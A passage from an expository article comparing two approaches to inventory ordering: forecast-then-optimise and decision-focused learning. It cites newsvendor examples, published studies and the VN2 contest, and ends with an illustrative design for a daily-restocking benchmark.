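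A newsvendor example shows both cases. Suppose a leftover costs $1, a shortage costs $99, and the shop has seen 100 days of demand. It can fit a normal distribution and stock its 99% quantile, or stock the second-highest demand of the 100 days, which would have been as cheap as any other level over that period. Choosing a normal distribution to minimise past costs can lead to the same second option, because any number is the 99% quantile of some normal distribution. The table gives the average extra cost compared with the best possible stock level:

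| | Demand is normal | Demand is exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a normal distribution first | about 2% | at least 29% |
| Minimise the cost of past decisions | about 9% | about 12% |

A normal distribution misses the exponential's long upper tail, so the 29% would remain even with unlimited data. Fitting first does better when the assumption is right because it uses all 100 days to estimate the distribution, while the other method relies mainly on the two or three highest.

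Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, also found that plugging predictions into the decision problem can reduce regret significantly faster, as data accumulate, than training on the decision. Their result covers problems whose cost is proportional to the unknown values, such as finding the cheapest route. Liu attributes the slower learning to lost information, since many different predictions lead to the same decision and therefore receive the same loss.

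Mandi and colleagues tested ten decision-focused methods and ordinary prediction on seven problems, and the results depended on the problem. In one, a linear model predicts the costs of 40 links in a small grid, and the solver finds the cheapest path. When the true relationship was linear, ordinary prediction had the lowest regret. When it was strongly nonlinear, nearly all the decision-focused methods did better. They also did clearly better at finding paths across images of maps. But in a portfolio problem, four of the ten had higher regret than ordinary prediction, and in scheduling machines around Irish electricity prices, some did better and some worse.

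*A data-driven newsvendor problem* (Huber, Müller and colleagues, 2019) used sales from a large German bakery chain to separate three possible gains from data: a better demand forecast, a distribution based on past errors instead of an assumed one, and an order quantity estimated directly. Machine learning beat traditional methods substantially if the dataset was large enough, and the better forecast mattered more than the other two. *Data-driven Inventory Optimization* (Müller, 2020) extended this to several products that customers substitute for one another. The integrated method beat the benchmark on one dataset and was competitive on the other, mainly because it could use additional data such as weather and store location.

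Bartosz Szabłowski's winning entry in VN2, a contest scored on costs, also made the forecast before considering the costs. It divided each series by its own scale, trained a separate model for each of the next three weeks, and then applied an ordering rule based on the two costs. He chose this design because it was easier to train and made it clear whether a problem came from the forecast or the rule. One contest does not show that an entry trained directly on decision costs could not have won.

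The theory may also explain why Kourentzes and colleagues gained so much from training on stock outcomes. Their model had two parameters and assumed normal errors, so it probably could not represent demand well. A company with a flexible model and years of data has less to gain, and could start by checking whether its quantile forecasts are accurate at the level it uses.

### An example: daily restocking

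The following task combines these steps for a retailer that restocks its shops every day. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | Specification |
|---|---|
| Data | 2,000 store–product pairs with three years of daily sales, prices and promotions, and a record of when each product was out of stock |
| Holdout | The last 364 days, without scoring the first 28, so that the starting stock doesn't affect the results |
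| Forecasts | Every evening, the 67%, 83%, 91%, 95% and 98% quantiles of total demand over the next two days |
| Ordering rule | Order up to the chosen quantile, counting stock in the shop and on the way |
| Delivery | On the second morning after the order |
| Leftover cost | 1% of the purchase price per unit per night |
| Shortage cost | 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times the leftover cost, which correspond to the five quantiles |

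Suppose a product costs the shop $10 and each missing unit costs ten times as much as each leftover one. On Monday evening, the shop has 5 units and expects 4 more on Tuesday morning. The model's 91% quantile for Tuesday and Wednesday together is 14, so the rule orders another 5, which arrive on Wednesday. If customers want 7 units on Tuesday, 2 are left over and cost $0.20, or 1% of the product's cost each. If customers then want 9 on Wednesday, the shop has only 7, and the 2 missing units cost $2. The simulator repeats this for every product, day and cost ratio. Changing the 1% would scale every model's cost by the same factor, so it wouldn't change the ranking.

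The hardest part is getting data on true demand. In VN2, about 43% of past weeks had no sales, and about a quarter of those zeros came from empty shelves. Entrants can treat the weeks with empty shelves as missing when they train, as the winner did, but the simulator needs the true demand. Leaving out the days when a product sold out would favour low forecasts, because demand tends to be high on those days. The best solution would be for the retailer to hold generous stocks of the 2,000 products during the holdout year, which would cost it money.

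For each model and cost ratio, the organisers would report

- the total cost in dollars, divided by that of a baseline that uses quantiles of two-day sales over the previous eight weeks;
- the units left over, the units short and the bias of the forecasts;
- the pinball loss on two-day demand, weighted by purchase price, which doesn't depend on the ordering rule;
- the computing time;
- a 95% interval for the difference in cost from the best model.

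The intervals should come from resampling whole weeks, because a heatwave or a public holiday affects many products at once. The organisers would name a winner at a given ratio only if its lead is clear in both halves of the year, and otherwise declare a tie. They would also repeat the simulation with orders rounded up to full cases, to see whether the ranking changes. Entrants who train their models on decision costs could submit orders instead of quantiles and compete on cost alone.

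The simulation still ignores substitution. If the shop runs out of one brand of yoghurt, some customers will buy another, so the shortage costs less than the lost margin on that brand. The results for a lower cost ratio are a better fit for a shop whose customers often do this.
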